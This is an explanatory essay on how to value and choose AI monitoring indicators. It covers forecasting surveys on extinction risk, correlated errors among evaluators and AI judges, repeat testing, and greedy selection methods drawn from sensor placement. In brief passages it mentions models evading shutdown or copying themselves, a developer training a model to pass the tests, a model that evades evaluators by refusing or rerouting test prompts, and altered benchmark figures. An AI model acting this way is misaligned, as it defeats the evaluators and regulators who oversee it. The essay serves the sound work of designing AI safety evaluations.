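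The same answer shows that the score is a poor measure of the indicator's value for a particular decision. A regulator who shared these beliefs and required safeguards at a 20 per cent risk would gain nothing from the indicator, because even a bad result would put the risk at only 10 per cent. With a 1 per cent threshold, the indicator would capture 45 per cent of the EVPI.

### Whose beliefs to use

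The experts put the risk of extinction at 17 per cent on average and the superforecasters at 0.25 per cent. Both groups valued evidence of concrete harm, but the experts also valued evidence about alignment, which barely changed the superforecasters' estimates. On the last question in the table, if no capable and aligned AI exists by 2070, the experts would become more worried and the superforecasters slightly less worried, perhaps because the superforecasters would take it as a sign that nobody had built a very capable AI at all.

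The superforecasters found early and late questions about equally informative, but the experts found later ones more informative, with an average score of 0.63 per cent for questions resolving by 2030 and 5.9 per cent for those resolving later (p = .043). If a monitoring programme is designed around the experts' views, the indicators they would learn most from may therefore arrive too late to act on.

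In the first round, McCaslin and colleagues tried guessing what the experts would say, which could save an institute money if it worked. Five colleagues who knew the experts' views well stood in for them. For the 2030 questions, the stand-ins' ratings had a strong negative correlation with those the experts later gave. A question about AI systems buying goods by themselves, picked at random from the bottom half of the list, ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions.

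Where two camps share control of a decision, a budget holder may want an indicator that would bring them closer together. *Value of discrimination* scores indicators on this. It measures the disagreement between two people by how much each would gain from adopting the other's belief if the other were right, again using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

value of discrimination = disagreement now − expected disagreement once the answer is known

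An official might put the danger at 20 per cent and a sceptical colleague at 1 per cent. The official thinks it 80 per cent likely that an outside laboratory will catch a model evading shutdown, and would move to 24 per cent if it did and 4 per cent if it didn't. The colleague thinks it 10 per cent likely, and would move to 8 or 0.2 per cent. To weight the two cases, the method takes the geometric mean of their odds (4 to 1 and 1 to 9), which gives 2 to 3, or a 40 per cent chance. Learning the answer should then remove about three quarters of their disagreement. Like percentage of maximum VOI, this measure does not account for the decision at stake. If the laboratory did catch the model, the two would still be on opposite sides of a 20 per cent threshold and would still disagree about safeguards. The measure can also be negative, when an answer is likely to increase disagreement.

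Real questions have done far less to settle disagreements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, that would explain why they disagreed. One of the best questions was expected to close 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the groups, about 5 per cent. The sceptics generally discounted theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them. One of the strongest questions for both sides was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that models could do things such as copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Finding no such abilities by 2030 would also reassure the worried group. So the kind of tests that AI institutes already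 run may be among the better indicators for narrowing the dispute, even if most of the gap would remain.

### Detecting overlap

Scores for single questions can mislead, just as separate prices for the two garages' battery tests can. For example, an outcome might have a 10 per cent chance and two warning events, each 20 per cent likely and each raising the risk to 25 per cent. A question about either event scores 7.9 per cent on its own. If the two events always happen together, the pair of questions also scores 7.9 per cent. If they never happen together, the outcome occurs only when one of them does, so the absence of both rules it out and the pair scores 31 per cent.

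To find out which case applies, an analyst has to ask about combinations. McCaslin and colleagues did this with four of the superforecasters' top questions, which have 16 possible combinations of answers. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each combination and the risk of extinction if it occurred. On average, they would be 10.7 times as worried as now if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as worried if none did. An analyst can use these answers to score any subset of the four questions and see what each one adds to the rest. Each further question doubles the number of combinations, so ten questions would need 1,024. The adversarial collaboration didn't ask about combinations, and its organisers admit that they don't know how its questions are related.

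### Do the answers hold up?

The superforecasters rated most of the questions twice, about two months apart. For questions resolving by 2030, their quick first scores had almost no correlation with their considered second ones (0.03). The person whose answer gave the shutting-out question 25 per cent had given it 1.8 per cent the first time. Everyone who answered the quick survey scored the question on deep-learning revenue at zero. It survived the first cut only because the stand-ins for the experts favoured it, and it later came second among the 2030 questions. For questions resolving later, the correlation was 0.99, largely because of a few large scores, and for most of those questions it was between 0.1 and 0.4.

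Some of this instability may come from the difference between thinking for one minute and thinking for twenty, and from changes to the wording of some questions between rounds. The task is also hard, and many forecasters at first broke the rules of probability by rating the event and extinction together as more likely than extinction alone. The survey software caught these errors and asked for new answers, but forecasters could make their answers consistent without thinking carefully about them.

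Some forecasters also changed their estimates before any of the questions had resolved. Between July 2023 and the survey of combinations in early 2024, two of the seven superforecasters raised their estimates of extinction risk about fourfold, one from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent and the other from 1 to 4.2 per cent. The news of those months may have changed their minds, or the exercise itself may have. For most of the questions, the average forecaster had expected even a positive answer to raise the risk less than fourfold.

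People also disagree about whether a given warning is bad news. The experts in the 2024 study would roughly double their estimate of extinction if AI shut people out of ordinary life by 2030. Commenting on the study, the Forecasting Research Institute noted that in the adversarial collaboration, a series of warnings with heavy deaths or damage would have lowered the estimate, mainly because society would become aware of the danger. The worried participants in that collaboration included many of the same people. A copy of a public market on Manifold, *Conditional on the following events*, shows a similar split. Traders put extinction at 13 per cent if deep-learning revenue doubles every two years until 2030 and at 5 per cent if it doesn't, so their overall estimate should lie between the two. But they also put it at 13 per cent if developers never have to shut down a power-seeking AI before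 2050. These prices are consistent only if such a shutdown would lower their estimate, whereas both groups in the study had treated it as bad news.

Nobody can yet check whether forecasters will change their minds as they said they would. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) posted ten of the study's questions publicly that August, but the scored questions from the interviews don't resolve until 2030 at the earliest. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the same people again then. Updating as promised would show that a forecaster is consistent, but not that the forecasts are accurate. Most evidence of forecasters' accuracy covers questions that resolve within two years, and there is little on conditional forecasts over any period.

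### Is the forecasting worth paying for?

The method takes a lot of labour. Eight people spending 20 minutes on each of the 75 questions would have needed 200 hours in total, so the researchers used the one-minute round to reduce the number of questions. Experts enjoyed the interviews but were much less willing to rate questions afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future and perhaps giving some of the work to language models.

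In 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold attacked the whole field in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. The forecaster argued that effective altruist donors had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, yet nobody could point to the clearly better decisions that so much money should have produced. The institute's chief executive replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that its work had informed AI companies' safety policies and American national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. That may well be true, but donors can't give the claim much weight without seeing the details.

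The reply also concedes that typical experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress, and says the institute is trying to identify the people who forecast it best. A short track record may not be enough to identify them. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the essay cited a survey of resolved AI predictions in which people who expected AI's major milestones before 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. The survey had few questions, so it is weak evidence either way.

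The chief executive expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper soon, and notes that AI doesn't get bored of producing the huge number of conditional forecasts this method needs. That would remove most of the labour cost and make surveys of combinations practical for more than four questions. AI forecasters would also be easier to test because they can answer thousands of questions that resolve quickly, though good results on those would be only indirect evidence of their accuracy on questions about 2070.

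The reply gives one public example of forecasts affecting spending on indicators. In an earlier tournament run by the institute, forecasters predicted that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, and the results showed that progress on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's effects. The funder Coefficient Giving later invited proposals for better benchmarks, and the institute says it was told that these findings played a part. The findings are too broad to depend on small differences in a question's score, such as 1.4 versus 1.7 per cent.

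## The value of measuring the same thing again

The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories did not specify how many evaluation organisations a company should admit. The driver with two garages needed only one of them, because both meters always gave the same reading. Most duplicate checks in AI monitoring fall between that case and a fully independent test, and their value depends largely on how often they are wrong at the same time.

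### How many independent sources a group is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose n teams each estimate a model's true success rate on some kind of task. Each team's error averages zero and has variance σ² (the average squared error), and any two teams' errors have correlation ρ. No team is better than another, so the best way to combine the estimates is to average them. The error of that average has variance

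[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

The first term in the brackets adds up the teams' own variances, and the second adds ρσ² for every pair of teams, counted in both orders. If the errors were independent, m teams would have an average with variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal gives the equivalent number of independent teams:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As the number of teams, n, grows, the equivalent number of independent teams, m, approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of ρ = 0.25, ten teams provide about as much information as three independent ones, and adding more teams can never raise m above four.

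| Error correlation | 2 sources | 3 sources | 10 sources | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

The limit exists because each team's error has a part that all the teams share and a part that is its own. Averaging shrinks the teams' own parts but not the shared part. If every team uses a test with the same mistakes in its answer key, those mistakes will bias the eleventh team's result just as they biased the first ten.

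### Errors, not scores

The ρ in the formula is the correlation between the benchmarks' errors, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between their scores. Scores on two benchmarks tend to rise together because newer models are better at both, as good benchmarks should show. Suppose the variance of true ability across models is nine times the error variance of any one benchmark, and the benchmarks' errors are independent. The scores then have a correlation of 0.9. Using 0.9 for ρ would imply that ten benchmarks provide only as much information as 1.1 independent ones, when they provide as much as ten. Published correlations between benchmark scores can help decide which benchmarks to drop, but they shouldn't be used for ρ.

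The same difficulty arises in studies of human experts. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modeled why experts agree and found that overlap in the evidence they see matters most. They describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising from the same five pieces of information, and the forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Based on this figure and higher ones in medicine, economics and sport, they suggest that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. They may be right, but some of the agreement at *Time* presumably arose because the forecasters were right, so 0.60 probably overstates the correlation of their errors.

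Measuring ρ properly requires knowing the true answers. Researchers know them, at least roughly, for AI judges, the language models that many evaluations now rely on to grade other models' work. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, checked judges' choices between pairs of answers against trusted labels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested judges on language-reasoning questions, each answered by 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports the same calculation for a panel that checks product data for online shops.

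| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Independent judges it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three leading models in the second row come from rival companies and were each right more than 90 per cent of the time, yet all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Hossain and colleagues don't identify the cause. One possibility is that some of the trusted labels are wrong, since good judges would then be marked wrong on the same items. In Kohli's panel, the nine judges were right 90.9 per cent of the time when they all agreed. Nine independent judges of that quality would almost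 never all agree on a wrong answer.

Adding a different kind of judge helps more than adding another similar one. In *SynthAVE*, the average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new prompt for a model already in use added little. Hossain and colleagues found that six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and that adding five weaker models, which made different mistakes, raised this to 3.8. But the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models in the table without the weaker ones. The equivalent number of independent judges measures how much averaging reduces error, not how good the panel is.

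Ignoring shared errors also makes results look more certain than they are. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes, which an analyst might treat as 1,000 independent observations. In the worst-affected category of questions, 28 per cent of such samples showed a statistically significant difference when Hossain and colleagues counted every vote separately, but not when they counted each pair of answers once.

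### A second and a third test

The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates. The regulator in the safeguards example gets a yes or no from test A and must make a yes-or-no decision, so the value of a repeat has to be calculated from the decision itself. Suppose the regulator can repeat test A and the errors are independent given the model's true state. By the earlier shortcut, the value of any rule for acting on the results, in millions of dollars, is 8 times the share of dangerous models it catches minus 18 times the share of safe models it flags.

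| Tests | Best rule for requiring safeguards | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Value | Added by last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 80% | 10% | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 2 | Both positive | 64% | 1% | 4.94 | 0.34 |
| 3 | At least two positive | 89.6% | 2.8% | 6.66 | 1.72 |
| 4 | At least two positive | 97.3% | 5.2% | 6.84 | 0.18 |
| 5 | At least three positive | 94.2% | 0.9% | 7.38 | 0.54 |

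The second test adds very little because the regulator has to release the model when the two results disagree, even though a single positive result would have led it to require safeguards. A positive result multiplies the odds of danger by 8 and a negative one multiplies them by 2/9, so a split result raises the odds by a factor of only 1.78. This brings the probability of danger to 0.165, which is below the regulator's threshold of 0.20. Releasing models with split results avoids nearly all the false alarms, which saves 1.62, but it also misses dangerous models that one test would have caught, which costs 1.28.

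With three tests, the regulator can follow the majority. Two positives and one negative put the probability of danger at 0.61, so one mistaken negative no longer cancels a correct positive. Following the majority catches more dangerous models than a single test does and flags far fewer safe ones.

If each test costs $1 million, a budget holder who considers one repeat at a time will reject the second test, because it adds only $0.34 million in value, and will never consider the third. Together, the second and third tests add $2.06 million, slightly more than their $2 million cost. Methods that choose indicators one at a time can miss worthwhile repeats in the same way.

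For some decisions, a test is valuable only if it is repeated. A single test A was worth nothing to the regulator with ten times as much to lose, but two negative results lower the chance of danger to 0.5 per cent. That is below the regulator's 2 per cent threshold, so it can lift the safeguards, which makes the pair of tests worth $10.66 million.

All these figures assume independent errors. If the second test has a 50% chance of copying the first result, it adds 0.17 instead of 0.34 for the original regulator, and if it always copies, it adds nothing. If there is a 50% chance that every repeat copies the first result, the tests' combined value can never exceed 6.3, however many repeats the regulator buys. With independent repeats, it would approach 8, the value of perfect information. Clemen and Winkler made the general point that the value of dependent sources can level off well below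 that of perfect information.

### When nobody knows the correlation

A funder may know how accurate each of two tests is but not how their errors are related, because nobody has run both on the same set of known cases. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) proved that, with two states and two actions, using the best single source and ignoring the rest gives the highest guaranteed payoff, meaning the expected payoff under the least favourable correlation. If one source is strictly the best and every result is possible in both states, any strategy that draws on more than one source has a lower guaranteed payoff.

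Suppose the regulator has both test A, worth 4.6, and the wide-net test, worth 2.2, which catches more dangerous models but raises more false alarms. If their errors are independent, the regulator does best to require safeguards only when both tests are positive, and the pair is worth 5.54. But the wide-net test might flag every model that test A flags, plus some others. A model that only the wide-net test flags then has a 7.7 per cent chance of being dangerous, so the regulator releases it, and the wide-net test never changes the decision. Because this overlap is possible, no strategy can guarantee more than 4.6.

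The proof generalises this. With each source, the regulator can achieve certain combinations of catches and false alarms. When the sources are correlated in the least helpful way, using all of them adds only random mixtures of those combinations. With two actions, the value is the catches times one fixed weight minus the false alarms times another, so no mixture is better than the best combination in it, which the regulator can achieve with one source.

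The theorem gives any second source a guaranteed value of zero, whatever its price and however high the stakes, because it assumes the worst possible correlation between the sources. The rule that requires two positives does worst when the tests' positive results overlap as little as possible on dangerous models and as much as possible on safe ones. The rule is then worth 4.2, which is 0.4 less than using test A alone, whereas it is worth 0.94 more than test A alone if the errors are independent. If these are the only two possibilities, a funder who gives independence more than a 30 per cent chance should expect to gain from using both tests.

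A funder should therefore reject the worst-case assumption when it has even rough evidence about the correlation, such as the figures for AI judges. It should also be wary of the assumption when it doesn't trust the stated accuracy of any one test, because the theorem takes each source's error rates as known, and relying on a single source is risky if those rates are wrong. The assumption makes more sense when someone is working against the regulator, because a developer who learns how both tests work and trains a model to pass them can create the overlap that makes the second test useless.

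The result also weakens when there are more actions to choose from. De Oliveira and colleagues give the example of a health agency whose patients have either Covid or flu, with one treatment for each. Coughing is the better guide to the Covid treatment and fever to the flu treatment. Using each symptom for the treatment it suits guarantees 17 units of benefit, compared with 15 from using either symptom for both decisions. With two states, the number of sources needed is at most one less than the number of actions. A regulator that could also choose light safeguards might therefore need two tests, one for deciding whether to act at all and one for deciding whether to go beyond light safeguards.

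### The same test, another team or another method

A funder can duplicate a measurement in several ways, which remove different errors. The cheapest way is to have the same team repeat the test, which averages out random variation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, varied the prompts and settings for one open model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much, so Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this benchmark. All 16 runs use the same questions and software, so averaging them does not remove errors caused by faults in either.

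A second team using the same method can catch faults in the first team's set-up. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 65 per cent on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55 per cent, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't identify which ones, because people who run benchmarks often don't publish their settings. Score gaps can be larger on tasks where a model works as an agent. Changing only the software that runs the agent moved one model's score on a coding benchmark by as much as 15 points.

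The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, is a more dramatic example. The ARC Prize Foundation, which owns it, ran every model with deliberately simple software. OpenAI pointed out in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this software discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and, when the record grew too long, dropped its oldest part. When OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning kept and the old record summarised, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

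OpenAI stood to benefit from that result, but the foundation's later tests confirmed it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used the developer's features. The foundation now publishes both figures. It regards the lower one as a fair comparison between companies and the higher one as a measure of how well a model does with its developer's tools. A regulator worried about misuse should probably look at the higher figure, because a capable attacker would use those tools too.

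If ten teams had repeated the original test with the original software, they would all have got the same low score. A majority vote is the wrong rule for errors of this kind, because teams' failure to draw out an ability is only weak evidence that the model lacks it, while a single team getting the model to do something dangerous under controlled conditions is nearly conclusive evidence that it can.

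Measuring with a different method can reveal things that repeating the same test would miss. When CAISI (2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reproduced the developer's score on GPQA Diamond, so a funder who had paid only for that rerun would have found no discrepancy. But while the model performed about as well on the developer's chosen benchmarks as American models released about two months earlier, on CAISI's benchmarks, some of them never published, it only matched one released about eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which answers the suspicion that an American agency picked those on which a Chinese model did badly. The two sets of benchmarks also test somewhat different skills, however, so part of the gap may not be due to an error by either CAISI or the developer.

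*Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* found that when people estimate correlations, averaging over more experts generally improves accuracy much more than having one expert use more methods. But each expert has their own knowledge, while two teams running the same benchmark use the same questions. For automated tests, once one outside team has checked the set-up, adding a new method is likely to be a better use of the budget than having another team repeat the test.

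### Cover, detection and credibility

An exact copy of a test adds no precision, but it can still be worth paying for as insurance against losing access. Suppose test A's provider has a one in five chance of losing access to the next model. The test is then worth 0.8 × 4.6, or 3.68. Now add a second provider that would get exactly the same reading and runs the same risk independently. The chance that at least one provider can test the model rises to 96 per cent, and the value rises to 4.42. The copy adds 0.74, more than twice what an independent second reading adds when access is secure.

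A repeat measurement guards against the failure of the first only to the extent that the two fail independently. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a less capable model. Paying another outside tester would not have helped. An assessor working inside the company or a government institute with special access might have got round the problem.

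Repeating a measurement also helps detect mistakes and manipulation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI changed its published hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra, or how often the model makes things up, from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back within about a day. OpenAI said it was correcting the figures to give its best estimates. An outside measurement could have shown which figure to believe, but the benchmark was internal, and two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document didn't even give the number of test items. A funder who wants the option of a second measurement may first have to insist that the method be published.

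Forlini also recalls that Meta's former chief AI scientist admitted the company had "fudged" benchmark results for its Llama 4 model. Yet when Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond on eight models, including a Llama 4 model, it found no significant difference from the reported score for any of them. Seven of the reported scores came from the developers, and the eighth from an outside evaluator whose result the developer had endorsed. For the Llama 4 model, Meta had reported 69.8 per cent and Epoch AI measured 67.0. Given the uncertainty in its measurement, Epoch AI could have detected only an exaggeration of about five and a half points or more, and only on GPQA Diamond.

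Those eight reruns changed no conclusions, but they gave people who distrust AI companies a reason to believe the companies' figures. The method can estimate the value of such reruns. Suppose a foreign regulator faces the same decision as the one in the safeguards example and has only a developer's report of test A. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer would report a negative result whatever the test found. The report is then worth 2.3 to this regulator instead of 4.6, and a rerun by a team it trusts restores the missing 2.3. An identical rerun would be worth nothing to a regulator that already trusted the developer. If a developer that hides one bad result would hide them all, a second test by the developer, with errors independent of the first, would add only 0.17 for the sceptical regulator.

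## Choosing a set of indicators under a budget

The second and third runs of test A were worth buying together but not one after the other, so a budget holder can't choose indicators by valuing each one alone and working down the list. If V(S) is the value of a set of indicators S, c(S) is its cost and B is the budget, the problem is to find the set with the highest V(S) among those with c(S) ≤ B.

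With 20 candidate indicators, a computer can check every possible set, since there are just over a million. With 100 candidates, there are more than 17 trillion ways to choose ten, as Malings and Pozzi (2019) point out in *Submodularity issues in value-of-information-based sensor placement*. The usual alternative is *greedy selection*, which starts with the best single indicator and then repeatedly adds the one that most increases the value of the set. Choosing ten from 100 this way takes only about 1,000 valuations. Engineers who place sensors in buildings and water pipes face the same problem, and they have worked out how far greedy selection can fall short of the best set.

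### Diminishing returns and the 63 per cent guarantee

In *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008) asked which few locations in a laboratory with 54 temperature sensors would best predict the temperature everywhere else. To answer this, they needed a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of temperatures and so shows how well a reading in one place predicts the temperature in another.

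A common method puts each new sensor where the temperature is most uncertain given the sensors already in place. This tends to push sensors to the edges of the room, where part of the area that each could inform about lies outside the walls. Krause and colleagues instead maximised the *mutual information* between the chosen locations and the rest:

MI(S) = H(rest) − H(rest | readings at S)

H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier to score forecasters' questions. Mutual information is therefore how much the readings reduce uncertainty about the places without sensors, and maximising it puts sensors in more central positions.

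Mutual information has diminishing returns, a property that mathematicians call *submodularity*. If every item in S is also in a larger set T, and x is in neither, then

V(S with x) − V(S) ≥ V(T with x) − V(T)

George Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that diminishing returns guarantee a greedy buyer a minimum share of the best possible value. Let V* be the value of the best set of k items. Adding that whole set to what the buyer already holds would bring the value to at least V*. Because returns diminish, the k items can't add more together than the sum of what each would add alone, so at least one of them closes at least 1/k of the gap between the current value and V*. The greedy buyer always chooses the item that adds the most, so each purchase closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k purchases, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of V*. This guarantees the buyer 75 per cent of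 the best value with two items, 65 per cent with ten, and at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, with any number.

The proof requires that V is submodular, is zero for the empty set, and never falls when the buyer adds an item. Mutual information violates the last condition because it returns to zero once every location has a sensor and there is nothing left to predict. Krause and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds, to within a small error, if there are many more than 2k possible locations. An institute choosing 10 indicators from 20 would not meet that requirement.

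Maximising information about hidden quantities, such as a model's true abilities, makes more sense for such an institute. Krause and Guestrin (2005), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that this kind of information is submodular and never falls as measurements are added, provided that the measurements are independent given the hidden quantities. Without that condition, submodularity can fail. For example, seeing one of two tossed fair coins reveals nothing about whether they match, but seeing both settles it. Krause and Guestrin also prove that no fast method can guarantee more than 63 per cent of the maximum information in general unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

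Greedy selection usually does much better than its guarantee. When Krause, Singh and Guestrin chose up to five locations from 16, the greedy set was always within 5 per cent of the best. An analyst can also check a particular set after choosing it. The best set of k items can't be worth more than the chosen set plus the sum of the k largest gains from adding one more item, so if those gains are small, the chosen set is close to the best.

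### Indicators with different prices

AI indicators differ in price far more than temperature sensors do. *Submodular Optimization in Computational Sustainability* (Krause, 2012) shows that adjusting for price by buying whichever item adds most value per pound can lead to a very poor choice. For example, an institute with £1 million might be choosing between a £10,000 benchmark worth £20,000 and a £1 million human trial worth £1.5 million. The institute buys the benchmark first because it gives more value per pound. That leaves £990,000, which is too little for the trial, so the institute ends up with £20,000 of value.

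The remedy is to run the greedy method twice, once by value per pound and once by value alone, and keep the better set. This guarantees at least 39 per cent of the best value. To restore the 63 per cent guarantee, the analyst has to start from every affordable set of three items and complete each one by value per pound. With 100 candidates, that means up to 161,700 starting points, which is practical if valuing a set takes a fraction of a second.

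### Sensors in a city's water pipes

In 2006 a contest called the Battle of the Water Sensor Networks challenged engineers to protect a city's drinking water. The organisers supplied a model of a network with 12,527 junctions, any of which could hold a sensor. Krause, Leskovec and colleagues (2008) describe their entry in *Efficient Sensor Placement Optimization for Securing Large Water Distribution Networks*. They simulated all 3.6 million contamination scenarios in the contest, which differed in where and when the contaminant entered the pipes, and valued a set of sensors by the harm it would prevent:

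V(S) = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × (harm if nobody detects it − harm by the time a sensor in S first detects it)

This value is submodular because only the earliest detection counts. The more sensors are already in place, the less often a new one will detect an event first, and the less time it will save when it does.

The best places for 20 sensors depended on how the team measured success.

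| Aim | Contaminations detected | Reduction in people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest people affected | 34% | 83% |
| Most contaminations detected | 45% | 50% |
| A compromise | 42% | 78% |

The compromise cut the expected number of people affected from 1,534 to 334. An AI institute that judges its portfolio by how many incidents it catches could make the mistake in the second row by catching many small incidents but missing the ones that hurt the most people.

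The organisers compared the entries in 30 settings. In 26 of them, no other entry did at least as well as the team's on every measure and better on at least one. The next best entry met this standard in 21 settings. Simple rules of thumb did badly. For example, putting sensors at the junctions that serve the most people was no better than choosing junctions at random.

Krause and colleagues also showed how to allow for broken sensors. They average the value over the possible failures, and the average is still submodular. An AI institute could use the same method to allow for losing access to a company's models.

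The guarantee covers only the harm averted. If the best set would avert 99 per cent of the harm and leave 1 per cent, a set that just meets the guarantee could leave 37 per cent. The team proved that no fast method can guarantee anything about the remaining harm, again unless P equals NP. In practice the gap was small. On a test network of 129 junctions, ten sensors reduced the expected number of people affected from 900 to 91, and no placement could have reduced it below 74.

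Engineers still use greedy selection. *Observability and Generalized Sensor Placement for Nonlinear Quality Models* (2024) relies on it and the 63 per cent guarantee to place sensors that track several chemicals in drinking water.

### Why the guarantee fails for decisions

The water model assumes that sensors give no false alarms and that people stop drinking contaminated water as soon as one sensor detects it. A regulator whose tests give false alarms may need more than one positive result before it acts. In that case, the value of information for a decision is not submodular, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

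Malings and Pozzi illustrate the problem with three possible sensor locations and a budget for two sensors.

| Locations measured | Value |
|---|---|
| A | 3 |
| B | 2 |
| C | 2 |
| A and B | 4 |
| A and C | 4 |
| B and C | 10 |
| A, B and C | 12 |

A greedy buyer takes A first because it is the best single location, then adds B or C for a total of 4. The best pair is B and C, worth 10. A similar example is a traveller who prefers the train to driving but can't risk being late. The timetable alone doesn't help her because she doesn't know when a taxi would get her to the station, and the traffic report alone doesn't help either. She needs both to decide. With pairs like these, there is no limit to how badly a greedy buyer can do.

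The safeguards example shows the same effect with repeats of one test. If each run of test A costs $0.5 million and the errors are independent, the net value is $4.10 million for one run, $3.94 million for two and $5.16 million for three. A buyer who adds one run at a time and stops when the net value falls will stop at one run, though three is the best number.

These runs are independent given the model's true state, so they meet Krause and Guestrin's condition and the information they provide has diminishing returns. The first run adds 0.163 bits, the second 0.105 and the third 0.067. But the third run is worth more to the regulator than the second, because a result benefits the regulator only when it changes what the regulator does.

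Diminishing returns do hold for some portfolios, such as one made up entirely of laboratory demonstrations that can miss a dangerous ability but never give a false positive. One positive result is then enough for the regulator to require safeguards, just as one detection is enough in the water network. The set is worth $8 million times the share of dangerous models that at least one test catches, which is submodular however the tests' misses are related. A greedy buyer can therefore rely on the 63 per cent guarantee when choosing among such demonstrations, but not among benchmarks with frequent false alarms. This result applies only if the regulator would release the model without any tests.

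### When every reading needs a baseline

In Malings and Pozzi's main example, two parts of a structure may drift out of place over ten periods. Failing to correct a part that has drifted too far costs 100, and a correction costs 20, the same ratio as in the safeguards example. An engineer can measure either part in any period, which gives 20 possible measurements. The instruments are precise, but all the readings on one part share a large unknown error, such as one from a misplaced reference mark. The engineer knows that each part starts close to its proper position, so a reading in the first period reveals the error and makes later readings on that part useful. Without that first reading, the later ones are worth almost nothing.

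A greedy search starts with one part, chosen more or less at random. Once the first reading has revealed the shared error, each further reading on that part has some value, while any single reading on the other part still has almost none. The search therefore takes all ten readings on one part before any on the other, and that set is worth about 120. A backward search, which starts with all 20 measurements and repeatedly removes the one whose loss does least damage, leaves five readings on each part, worth about 240.

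AI benchmarks can create the same trap. A score on a new biology benchmark means little until someone has tested people or models of known ability on it. If an institute has such a baseline for hacking but not for biology, another hacking test will always look better than a first biology test. The institute could keep buying hacking tests for years because each purchase is reasonable when considered alone.

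### Ways out of a bad path

Removing items from the full set often works because it starts with every useful pair intact. In the three-location example, it drops A, which leaves the best pair. It also suits a budget holder who needs to cut a large portfolio, provided she revalues the remaining set after each cut. Otherwise, she might drop both of two identical tests.

She must also keep cutting after the first cut that lowers the net value. Five runs of test A have a net value of $4.88 million and four have $4.84 million, so if she stopped there, she would keep all five and never discover that three are better. Malings and Pozzi avoid this by cutting until nothing is left and then comparing all the sets they passed through. Their forward method likewise adds indicators until the budget runs out and then picks the best set, so it finds the three runs if the budget covers them.

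Neither the forward nor the backward method is always better. In the structural example, the forward method found a better set of four measurements. The backward method also takes more computing. It needs about 5,000 valuations to choose ten items out of 100, compared with about 1,000 for the forward method, and the analyst has to value very large sets.

Malings and Pozzi's other remedy combines value with entropy. The buyer buys greedily by value until the next item would add less than it costs, then takes the item that most reduces uncertainty, whether or not it would change a decision, and goes back to buying by value. In the structural example, this buyer took five readings on one part and then a first reading on the other. After that, further readings on the second part became valuable, and the set soon matched the value of the one found by working backwards.

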